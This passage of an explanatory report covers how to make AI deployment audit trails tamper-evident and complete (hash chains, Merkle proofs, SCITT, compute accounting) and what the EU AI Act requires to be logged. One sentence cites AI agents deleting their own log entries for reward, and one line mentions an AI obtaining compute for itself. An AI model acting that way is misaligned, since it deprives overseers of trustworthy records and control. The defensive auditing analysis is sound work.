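An auditor replays the chain by recalculating every hash and comparing it with the stored one. If somebody has changed GR-877 to 20%, the recalculated h2 will not match the stored h2. Overwriting the stored h2 only moves the mismatch to h3, which was calculated from the old h2.

But the same person could also recalculate h3. The calculation involves no secret, so anyone who can overwrite the whole log can produce a new chain with no mismatches. Deleting CH-12 is even easier, because AP-318 and GR-877 already form a valid chain. If somebody cuts records from the end of a valid chain, the rest is still valid and looks like a complete, shorter log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that design genomes, reports that the system's own log has this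 weakness.

Both tricks fail if someone outside the administrators' control has a copy of h3, because the rewritten chain ends in a different value and the shortened one ends in h2.

| What somebody does | Does replaying the chain reveal it? | Does comparing it with an outside copy of the latest hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits GR-877 and leaves the hashes alone | Yes | Yes |
| Edits GR-877 and recalculates the later hashes | No | Yes |
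| Deletes CH-12 | No | Yes, if the copy dates from after CH-12 |
| Never creates CH-12 | No | No |

Replaying a chain cannot by itself show that events have been deleted from the end, so Ojewale and colleagues go too far when they write that auditors can replay it to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail. Their library's checking function reports the number of events and the first mismatch. After the deletion of CH-12, it would report two events and no mismatch, and the auditor would need some other reason to expect three. Their design includes outside timestamping and write-once storage, either of which could address this problem, but only as options.

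The timing of the outside copy matters too. If the bank sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every midnight, somebody would have about 13 hours to delete CH-12, created at 11:05, without leaving a trace.

### Signatures, timestamps and write-once storage

Digital signatures add a secret that a plain hash chain lacks, the signer's private key. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. If the approval tool signs AP-318 and the platform's administrators do not have its private key, they cannot change the approved share to 20% without invalidating the signature. They can still delete CH-12. An administrator who controls every key can also re-sign a rewritten log, so signatures help most when each system or organisation holds its own key.

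A timestamping service signs a hash along with the time it received the hash. Some designs publish the hash on a blockchain instead, to avoid relying on a single company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes this for AI agents, claims only to show that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time. That would still be useful to the bank, because an approval for 20% that the approver wrote after a complaint in April and dated 15 March could not have a timestamp from March. The paper also notes that if the operator controls the log, an auditor still has to trust the operator, even if the log is append-only.

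Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted until a set date. The bank could store only the latest hash there, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests for its log of AI agents' permissions. Storing the full records would be better, because with only the hash, an auditor could tell that the log no longer matched but could not recover what CH-12 contained. The auditor should also check who can shorten the retention period or close the storage account.

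### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain is awkward if the auditor wants to check one record in a large log. To get from AP-318 to the latest hash, they would need every later record, including those of other teams. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left:

```
               root
             /      \
           e          f
         /   \      /   \
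        a     b    c     d
        |     |    |     |
  DR-2041 AP-318 GR-877 CH-12
```

Here a to d are the hashes of the four records, e is the hash of a and b together, and f is the hash of c and d. Suppose an auditor already holds the root and wants to know whether AP-318 is in the log. The platform gives them the record and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of a and f:

1. The auditor hashes AP-318 to get b.
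2. They combine a and b to get e.
3. They combine e and f, and compare the result with the root they hold.

If the two match, AP-318 is in the log exactly as they see it, and they have not had to read any other record.

Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a proof in a tree of n records needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes. For a million records this is 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes. If AP-318 were the second record in a chain of a million, the auditor would need the 999,998 records after it.

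The best-known use of Merkle trees for auditing is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. If somebody obtains a false certificate for a bank's website, the bank can find it in the logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the tree, inclusion proofs and *consistency proofs*, which show that an older version of the log is the unchanged beginning of the current one.

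Suppose the auditor saved the root on 9 March, when the bank's log had only three records. The platform now supplies c, d and e. The auditor hashes e with c to recompute the old root, then hashes e with the hash of c and d to recompute the new one. If both match, nobody has altered or removed the first three records. For a million records, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

These proofs do not stop a dishonest log operator from keeping two versions of the log. The platform could show one tree to the bank's internal auditor and another to a regulator, each with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The two auditors could detect the two versions by comparing roots, but only if they think to do so. Version 2.0 is still an experimental specification.

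### A standard for signed records: SCITT

The IETF has generalised this approach in an architecture called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which came out in June 2026, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe how an organisation can register signed statements with a separate transparency service. They concentrate on software, and their examples of statements include release approvals and deployment records. For the bank's approval, it could work like this:

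1. The approval tool signs AP-318, or only its hash if the content is confidential.
2. The transparency service checks the signature and applies its published registration policy.
3. It adds the statement to an append-only log.
4. It returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log.

An auditor can check the receipt offline with the service's public key. The architecture also requires the service to show everyone the same sequence of statements, which would prevent it from presenting two versions of the record, but leaves it to each service to find a way to do this.

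Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a receipt shows who made a statement but not whether the statement is true. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. A service need not log statements in the order people signed them, so if AP-318 appeared in the log after GR-877, an auditor could not conclude from this alone that the bank had deployed first and approved later.

The architecture is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which defines the programming interface for such a service, is slightly behind and had reached the queue for final editing by August. The draft recommends that services keep old public keys available for as long as anyone may need to verify a receipt. A bank could easily need those keys, because a mortgage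 complaint may arrive years after a pilot, when the service has already replaced its signing key.

### Events that nobody recorded

If the share of customers rose to 20% but CH-12 was never created, the chain would still replay correctly and every signature, receipt and proof would be valid. As Theodoro (2026) writes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, "a line never written leaves no gap in a chain". *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents that combines hash chains, Merkle trees and a blockchain, excludes completeness from its goals.

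Records can go missing without any dishonesty. Theodoro's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records were lost when several programs wrote to the same log at once. With two programs, 9.66% of records disappeared without an error message, and with eight, 31.32% did. Better software could probably prevent most of these losses, but an auditor who checked only the surviving records would not notice them. Theodoro also cites a study in which AI agents deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes without being asked, when this raised their reward.

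An incomplete record can still disprove a claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives three possible verdicts on a claim such as "somebody approved every increase in the assistant's audience". One unapproved increase contradicts the claim, however many other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the trail captured every increase. If the auditor has neither, the claim is undecidable. Zhao proves, under a formal model, that checking integrity cannot replace checking completeness.

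When the violation is that something is missing, an auditor can establish it only from a complete record. CH-12 has no approval in the bank's approval tool, but this contradicts the claim only if the tool holds every approval, including any given by email.

### Ways to find or prevent missing records

The platform could require receipts for both DR-2041 and AP-318 before it assigns a GPU, and another before it raises the share of customers who get the model. Certificate Transparency relies on the same idea. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers to reject certificates that are not in a log, which gives the companies that issue certificates a strong reason to submit them. Requiring receipts is probably the best available remedy, because teams have to create the record before their model can run. It works only if every route to a GPU includes the check. An engineer who can log in to a machine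 and start a copy of the model by hand could bypass it, and an outage at the transparency service could delay an urgent fix.

**Sequence numbers** can reveal missing records. If the log goes from DR-2041 to DR-2043, an auditor can ask about DR-2042. They do not reveal records missing from the end of the log, or actions that never got a number, such as the copy the engineer started by hand. Theodoro tested a counter in simulations that removed records from the logs of real AI agents. The method gave a range intended to contain the true number of actions 95% of the time. The range contained it in 94.4% of samples when records went missing independently, in 0.2% when 5% of actions bypassed the numbering, and in none when records disappeared in blocks of 12.

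**Estimating from several logs.** Theodoro's main proposal borrows a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the platform's log shows 80 deployment changes in a year, a separate network log shows 60, and 48 are in both. The network log recorded 48 of the platform's 80, or 60%. If it recorded 60% of all changes, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two logs together contain 92 different changes, so about eight are in neither.

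In a live test with software that actually lost records, a version of this method gave a range containing the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. Without a record of the system's final state, the range contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs. This suggests that the bank should save the actual traffic settings and list of running copies, as well as the messages that changed them.

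The estimate can also be badly wrong without warning. In one simulation, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that left no mark on the final state. The range then contained the true total in only 18.7% of samples but was barely wider than before. An auditor also cannot use even a good estimate to find out which eight changes are missing or who made them.

**Separate custody.** The people who deploy models should not control the only record of what they deployed. NIST's security controls for US government systems include separation of duties and protection of audit information. At the bank, one group could run the approval tool, another the scheduler, and a third the store that receives copies from both. Separate copies matter for schedulers such as Slurm, whose administrators can edit some finished records. In Zhao's worked example, an AI agent's log contains a user's confirmation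 for an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching grant. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the confirmation as approval. Separation is weaker if all the groups report to the same manager, and it fails if they collude.

**Comparison with outside records.** Zhao recommends comparing a log, in both directions, with an outside record that the log's writer does not control and in which every relevant action must appear. An event found only in the outside record points to an omission from the log, and an event found only in the log may have been invented.

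If the bank rents its GPUs, the cloud company's bill is a good record to compare with the trail. The team held 1,296 GPU-hours, so a bill for 1,464 would leave 168 unexplained, enough to run one extra GPU for a week. A bank that owns its GPUs could compare the trail with electricity use, but this is much less precise, because an A100 draws only up to about 400 watts, which would be hard to notice in the power use of a large data centre. To check the share of customers, the auditor would need traffic counts from the gateway that receives their questions.

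### Hardware receipts and compute accounting

A more ambitious idea is to have the chips produce the outside record. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a *guarantee processor*. It would monitor the data going in and out and sign receipts for the work done. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would erase its signing key. The proposal is mainly meant to help countries verify agreements about powerful AI, a much larger use than a bank's pilot.

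Receipts could show which model a chip ran and whether particular safeguards were in place. The devices could also combine detailed receipts into a simpler statement, so an auditor could learn the total amount of computing without seeing customers' questions.

Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting as a way to show that something did not happen. The owner of a data centre produces receipts for all its work and shows that they add up to its full capacity, once time when chips were idle or switched off is included. Petrie and colleagues count arithmetic operations, but this example uses GPU-hours. If the bank's platform has 100 GPUs, its capacity over 14 days is 33,600 GPU-hours. If the receipts cover only 33,432, somebody has to explain the missing 168. The engineer's extra copy would appear either in a receipt or in that gap, even if nobody had entered it in the audit trail.

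An auditor can't use the sum to detect a GPU that is missing from the register, because that GPU adds nothing to either side. The auditor would still need inspections or purchase records to check the register.

Most of this did not exist when Petrie and colleagues published their report. Some chips could already encrypt their work and confirm their configuration, and researchers had used such features to prototype private tests of AI models. But the report lists an open-source guarantee processor, a reliable way to log a chip's operations, and protocols for verifying claims about them as future research. It also recommends work on seals and cameras for chips already in use. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible, but they expect strong physical security and sophisticated verification to take several years, and early versions may have to compromise on both.

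Even when finished, the hardware could not detect the requester's purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for weaknesses in a computer system, where the chip cannot distinguish a user who means to repair them from one who means to exploit them. For the mortgage assistant, receipts might confirm the model version and the amount of work, but not whether the model was recommending mortgages.

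## What does the EU AI Act require to be logged?

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they run. Organisations that develop or use these systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The Act does not require them to record who asked for a deployment, who approved it or which GPUs the platform assigned. The bank's audit trail would go well beyond the Act's requirements even if the mortgage assistant were high-risk, which it probably isn't.

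### Which systems have to log, and from when

A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, and mainly concerns AI used as a safety component of those products.

Annex III includes systems that evaluate whether people are creditworthy. An assistant that only explains mortgages doesn't do this, so the Act would not require it to log anything. If it also judged whether a customer could repay a loan, it would generally be high-risk and would need logs. The Act probably doesn't require logs for most AI systems. In its published answers about the Act, the European Commission repeats an estimate from when it was preparing the original proposal that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

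The logging duties do not apply yet. For Annex III systems they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as the law is known, sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems
- 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems

The EU's Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and countries' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. The amendment did not change the wording of the three articles about logs (12, 19 and 26).

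Some sources still show the old dates. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the *Article 12* page has the new dates, but a separate copy of Article 19 still has 2 August 2026. The Commission's answers also predate the change.

A high-risk system that was already in service before the starting date may never have to log, because the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the bank builds a credit assessment tool and starts using it on 1 November 2027, it has no logging duties under the Act until it significantly changes the design. If it starts on 1 January 2028, it has those duties from the first day. An audit trail would be good evidence of whether the duties apply, because it shows when the tool entered service and when each new version replaced the last. For a tool that the bank buys, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached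 the EU market, so the bank would need the vendor's records too.

This rule is triggered when systems undergo "significant changes in their designs". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) instead says "substantially modified", which can mislead because the law defines "substantial modification" separately. The two tests may not always give the same answer.

Logging duties are less certain for Annex I systems. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19. A manufacturer of medical devices therefore can't yet be sure which logging duties it will have in 2028.

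### What Article 12 asks a system to record

Article 12 is mainly a requirement about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, which reproduces the official text, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant for:

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or which may result in a substantial modification
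2. post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience from the system's use
3. the deployer's own monitoring of how the system operates

The article does not list the events, so the provider has to work them out. For a credit assessment tool, they might include software errors, applications with unusual data, and cases where staff overrode its output.

These logs are meant to make the system's *functioning* traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. This is the main reason deployment requests fall outside Article 12. The bank's request (DR-2041) and approval (AP-318) existed before the assistant answered its first customer, and other software recorded them. The scheduler, not the assistant, assigned the four GPUs.

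Someone could argue for a broader reading based on the words "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes the definition. It covers a change made after the system enters service that the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. A new version of a credit assessment tool could qualify, and the log would then need to record at least which version was running and when it changed.

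The argument is fairly good for the version and the date, but weak for the requester, because an auditor can identify a modification without knowing who requested it. The increase from 5% to 20% of customers is a harder case, because it changes how many people the assistant reaches but not the assistant itself. The increase would probably matter under Article 12 only if the provider had designed and assessed the system for a small pilot.

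Article 12 sets minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which typically recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. These logs must show:

- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system checked
- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the result

The last item is the only part of Article 12 that requires logging people's identities. It follows from Article 14, which forbids deployers from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some police and border uses. An auditor could learn from the log who checked a match, but not who requested the system's deployment.

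Article 26(10) comes closer to describing a deployment request. Police who want to use such a system on recorded material to search for a suspect or a convicted person usually need authorisation from a court or another independent authority, in advance or within 48 hours. They must limit the search to what a specific investigation needs and document each use in the police file. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use and delete the personal data linked to it. The file should therefore contain a request, a purpose and a decision, which is most of what the bank's trail contains. But the authorisation is for a particular search, not for putting the system into service.

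### How much of the bank's trail the Act would cover

If the mortgage assistant were high-risk, the Act would cover its audit trail as follows.

| Part of the trail | Bank's record | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | employee-417, mortgage team | Nothing |
| Agent and pipeline | mortgage-agent, deployment-pipeline | Nothing |
| Stated intent | Customer pilot; explain mortgages | No record of it, but the provider must state an intended purpose and the deployer must follow the instructions |
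| Approval | AP-318, by employee-102 | No record of it, but the provider's quality system must set out who is responsible for what |
| Model version | Version 12 | Events that may result in a substantial modification, so probably changes of version |
| Allocation | Four A100 GPUs, by name | No record of it, but the instructions must state the hardware the system *needs* |
| Duration | 9 to 23 March | Start and end of each use, for remote biometric identification only |
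| Share of customers | 5%, later 20% | Nothing explicit |
| Events while running | Errors, unusual inputs | Automatic logs under Article 12 |

The allocation row could easily mislead a reader. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state "the computational and hardware resources needed", along with its expected lifetime and maintenance. An approver could use this to question a request for eight GPUs if the instructions specified two. But the figure would be the same for all of the provider's customers, and would not show what the bank's platform had assigned.

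The requirement in the approval row is also weaker than it seems. The European Commission confirms that the Act does not require any particular internal governance within a company, but providers of high-risk systems need an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. A chart that made the model risk team responsible for approvals might satisfy this, even if nobody could find out who had approved a particular deployment.

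According to the Commission's answers, AI agents are not a separate category under the Act, and the ordinary rules for AI systems and models apply to them, including the agent that submitted the request. Annex III does not list requesting GPUs as a high-risk use, so mortgage-agent would not need high-risk logs even if the assistant it deployed did.

### How long to keep logs and documents

The Act has two main retention periods, one for documentation and one for logs.

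| Who keeps it | What they keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (Article 18) | Technical documentation, quality system documentation, the declaration that the system complies, and related decisions by assessment bodies | 10 years after the system enters the market or service |
| Provider (Article 19) | Automatically generated logs under its control | A period appropriate to the intended purpose, and at least six months |
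| Deployer (Article 26(6)) | Automatically generated logs under its control | A period appropriate to the intended purpose, and at least six months |

The log period applies to both providers and deployers unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise, so six months is not an absolute minimum. It is not the standard period either. The purpose of a system that helps decide on 25-year loans arguably calls for much longer, because a borrower may not discover a problem for years. If the bank kept its logs for exactly six months, it could delete an entry from 9 March in September, and the entry would be gone if a customer complained the following spring.

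The European Commission's *Article 26* requires financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance, such as the bank, to keep the logs as part of the documentation they hold under financial services law. Article 19 sets the same rule for providers. Neither article sets a retention period for this documentation, so the bank would have to look to the financial rules. Treating six months as the minimum would still be safest.

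The phrase "under their control" creates a more serious gap. If a vendor runs the assistant on its own servers, the bank may hold no logs, so its duty to keep them would cover little. The vendor would have to keep them instead. But if only a cloud company controls the logs, neither article clearly requires anyone to keep them.

Contracts can close part of this gap. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The provider could use this agreement to secure access to logs. The requirement has exceptions for free and open-source tools. It also does not cover agreements between a provider and a deployer, so the bank would have to negotiate its own agreement with the provider.

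Having a retention policy is not enough either. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often cannot show that the policies cover the AI systems concerned, or that anybody knows how to retrieve the logs. This is a practitioner's observation and not a survey, but the bank could easily test it by asking someone to find the assistant's log for a particular morning.

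### Who can see the logs, and what happens if they are missing

A national authority can send the provider of a high-risk system a reasoned request for the information it needs to check the system. On request, the provider must also give the authority access to the automatic logs under its control. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities, but has no equivalent requirement to give access to logs. Authorities also have general powers to demand information under EU market surveillance law.

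The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over some systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to keep all data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order could cover a deployment trail, even though the Act does not require anyone to create one, but it could not recover requests that were never recorded. The bank's assistant would probably be outside the AI Office's remit because another company developed its base model. Some systems from financial institutions are also excluded.

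Failing to provide logging or to keep logs can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000.

A company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher for large companies. This could apply even to records that the Act doesn't require. For example, the bank could be fined if it answered an authority's question with a copy of grant GR-877 that somebody had edited to show 20% from the start.

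A voluntary trail could also reduce a fine. Authorities setting the amount must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and how responsible the organisation was given its technical and organisational measures. The original approval for 5% would help the bank argue that it had set a limit and that one employee had ignored it. But the trail would also show that nobody at the bank had noticed for a week.

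### Where stated intent matters

The provider sets a system's *intended purpose*, including the context and conditions of use, in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A bank employee cannot change the intended purpose by entering a different one in the purpose field of DR-2041.

Article 26(1) of the Act requires a deployer to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. The Act does not specify the measures, but a sensible one would be to compare each request with the instructions before deciding whether to approve it. If a vendor's instructions limited a credit tool to residential mortgages and a team at a bank wanted to use it for business loans, the approver should notice the mismatch. An audit trail with the stated intent, the version of the instructions and the decision would then be evidence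 that the bank had made the comparison.

Stated intent can also count against the bank. If a team's request had read "filter out weak applicants before they reach an adviser", the bank would struggle to claim later that it had regarded the assistant as an information service.

The consequences are greatest under Article 25, which can turn a deployer into a provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the amended text. Suppose the bank bought its mortgage assistant from a vendor that sells it only to explain products:

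1. The assistant is not high-risk, so neither company has logging duties under the Act.
2. The bank's team decides to use it to assess whether customers are creditworthy, which is a use in Annex III.
3. The bank has modified the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, so it becomes the provider.
4. The bank now has a provider's duties, including logging, technical documentation, a quality management system and an assessment of whether the system complies.
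5. The vendor is no longer the provider of that specific system. It must give the bank enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted technical access.

The last step does not apply if the vendor clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The bank would then have all the duties of a provider and no right under Article 25 to the vendor's help. An approver should therefore check for such a statement before agreeing to a new use.

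A company can also become the provider of an existing high-risk system by substantially modifying it, if the system remains high-risk afterward. Putting its own name on the system can have the same effect, though a contract can allocate the duties differently. If the bank renamed a vendor's credit tool and offered it as its own, it could become the provider even if the software was identical.

What counts as modifying an intended purpose is less clear. The definition depends on the provider's documents, and a bank that uses an assistant for credit checks has not changed those documents. Read literally, the bank has misused the system but has not modified its intended purpose. On a broader reading, using the system for a new purpose counts as a modification. The broader reading is more persuasive, because otherwise a company could put a system to a high-risk use without anyone having a provider's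 duties for it. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

A system's use can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Customers might start asking the assistant whether they could afford a particular loan, and the assistant might start answering. The trail would contain no request for this use, and the original entry would show that the approver had agreed only to explanations. These records would help establish what happened inside the bank, but the bank would still be responsible. The Act defines a deployer as the organisation or person under whose authority the system is used, and an employee who exceeds an internal limit is still working for the bank.

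Recommending a mortgage would break the team's own limit, "explain mortgages, do not recommend them", but would probably not make the assistant high-risk unless the recommendation involved judging the customer's creditworthiness. A deployment can therefore breach its stated intent without triggering Article 25.

More than two companies may be involved. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes between companies that develop a foundation model, those that fine-tune it, those that integrate it into a product and those that deploy it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that AI value chains in practice are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. If one company trained the base model, another adapted it for finance and a third built the assistant, the bank would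 need to know which company had made each change, so a trail that recorded only "version 12" would not be enough.

### Systems that a company builds for itself

A company can be a system's provider without selling it. Under the Act, *putting into service* includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". If the bank built a credit assessment tool and only its own staff used it, the bank would be both provider and deployer, so it would have to design the logging and keep the logs.

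When an AI developer uses its own unreleased model, whether Article 12's logging requirements apply depends on the task. Using the model to rank job applicants would make it a high-risk system, because Annex III covers recruitment. If the same model wrote code or requested GPUs for the company's researchers, it would normally not be high-risk, and Article 12 would not apply.

It is less clear whether the separate duties for general-purpose *models* cover this kind of internal use. They depend on placing a model on the market, which the Act defines as first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A developer can argue that it has not supplied the model to anyone.

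Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, supports a broader view. It treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, including for the developer's own use. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that wrote most of the code for a company's commercial products might be too essential to qualify. But recitals help interpret the articles and cannot create duties alone, so a developer with a strictly internal model has a reasonable case that the model duties do not apply. Even if they did, they would not require a record of each internal deployment.

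### Research, tests and pilots

Two exemptions cover research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The bank could not rely on either exemption merely by calling its pilot a test. The team planned to use real customers with real mortgages to find out whether the assistant's answers were good enough. If employees had played the customers in a closed environment, the second exemption would probably have applied.

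The boundary is harder to draw when a test has unexpected effects outside the laboratory. A developer might say that an agent was still under test and therefore exempt, while a regulator might reply that the test became a real-world one once the agent reached other people's systems. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate two AI companies over such incidents, which may show which view it takes. A deployment trail could be useful evidence in such a dispute because it would show what the developer had called the activity beforehand and what network access it had granted.

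The Act allows providers to test Annex III systems on the public before putting them into service, under a *real-world testing plan* that an authority approves. The plan describes the test's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. It is closer to DR-2041 than anything in Article 12 is. A plan for a high-risk version of the assistant would include its purpose, the 5% of customers involved and the 30-day duration, and the authority's decision would correspond to AP-318. The definition of the plan does not mention hardware, and an ordinary deployment does not need a plan.

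### Documentation for general-purpose models

The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, so the developer of the bank's base model may already be subject to them. Article 53 requires these developers to document the model, including its training, testing and evaluation, and to give information to companies that build it into their own systems. Developers of some free and open-source models are exempt from both requirements.

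The documentation includes the tasks the model is meant to perform and the computing power used to train it, but not the computing power customers later use to run it. The Act also uses training computation to identify the most powerful models, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer could therefore satisfy these rules by describing in detail how it trained a model, without listing where the model is running.

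The weakness of this approach is that the rules for high-risk systems cover only listed uses. If the bank deployed a general-purpose model to explain mortgages, the developer would have to describe the model, but neither the developer nor the bank would have to record the deployment. Supporters could argue that a developer often cannot know how thousands of customers use its model, and that records of use belong in the rules for high-risk systems.

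The Commission can request a developer's documents and fine the developer for not providing them. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

### The draft standards for logging

Article 12 leaves so much open that technical standards will largely determine what providers log. Two are in preparation, and neither was final at the last reported stage:

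| Standard | Published status | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, June 2026 | International description of how AI systems can log events |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft for comment, May 2026 | European standard that connects logging to the Act |

StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists the international standard as a final draft. As Smith explains, the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one maps it to the Act's requirements. Once the Commission has listed a European standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The international standard does not provide this benefit by itself. Providers can choose another method, but they have to document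 how it meets the requirements.

The public preview of CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), contains the scope, some definitions and the table of contents, but not the detailed requirements. The headings closely follow Article 12. They cover events that help to analyse hazardous situations, indicate potential substantial modifications, support post-market monitoring, or help the deployer to monitor the system. Another heading covers continual reassessment of which events to log. People appear only in the headings on remote biometric identification, as "natural persons involved in review". No heading mentions deployment requests, approvals or allocations.

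DIN has published the contents list of the 2025 draft of the international standard. The list groups the triggers for a log entry under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Triggers in normal operation include software errors, possible attacks, a user request, its result and the transfer of user information. Those under automated monitoring include unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's field and model drift, a gradual change in how well a model fits its data.

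The "user request" in this list probably means a question sent to a running system. At the bank, that would be a customer's question about fixed interest rates, not a team's request for eight GPUs.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the same draft in more detail. The information to log includes error codes and their severity, how the system handled each failure, the time, the component concerned, and user identifiers "where privacy permits". Not all logs have to be permanent, and each organisation decides who can read, write or delete them. Outside parties can have access only if they have permission and can keep the logs secure and delete them once they are no longer needed. VDE wrote its summary in December 2025, before the final draft, so the final version may differ.

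Under the condition on user identifiers, a provider could leave them out and still follow the draft, for example if data protection law did not allow it to keep them. Even a log with every identifier might not help an auditor find out who requested the assistant, because the identifiers would belong to the people using the system. At the bank, those people are customers, and the requester is employee-417.

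According to VDE, the draft does not impose a fixed format. A provider could therefore add a field for the deployment request, so every log entry from the assistant included DR-2041. The bank could then trace a customer's disputed conversation to the team that requested the assistant, which Article 12 alone would not make possible.

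## Which other rules require such records?

Outside the EU AI Act, several rules and proposals call for parts of a deployment trail. Most focus on either the customer's identity or the system's actions. The closest match is in finance, where EU law requires exchanges and investment firms to record orders much as the bank records its deployment request.

### Identifying the customers of computing providers

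If the bank rents its GPUs, the cloud company also holds records about the mortgage assistant. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make such companies identify customers who buy very large amounts of computing power. The idea comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to check who their clients are and who ultimately owns them.

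A provider would collect the customer's company name, proof of incorporation, directors and tax number, along with the names, birth dates, nationalities and identity numbers of key staff and owners. It would check all of this against government registries. The customer would give a high-level overview of what the computing power was for, and the provider would watch for use that did not match, such as training by a customer who had described a deployment. The provider would also record whether it supplied the computing power or refused. These suggestions cover the requester, the stated intent and at least the outcome of the request, but they include no retention period.

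The requester in these records would be the bank, not employee-417 or the mortgage team. Egan and Heim do consider AI agents, but as possible impostors. They want providers to make sure each customer is a genuine legal entity, so that an AI model could not obtain computing power for itself.

The mortgage assistant would fall far below the proposed threshold, which would start at roughly the computation used to train models such as GPT-4. Even at an A100's peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, the bank's 1,296 GPU-hours come to about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one seven-thousandth of the 10²⁵ that the EU AI Act uses to identify the most powerful models. The proposal also focuses on developing models and leaves large-scale deployment to later work.

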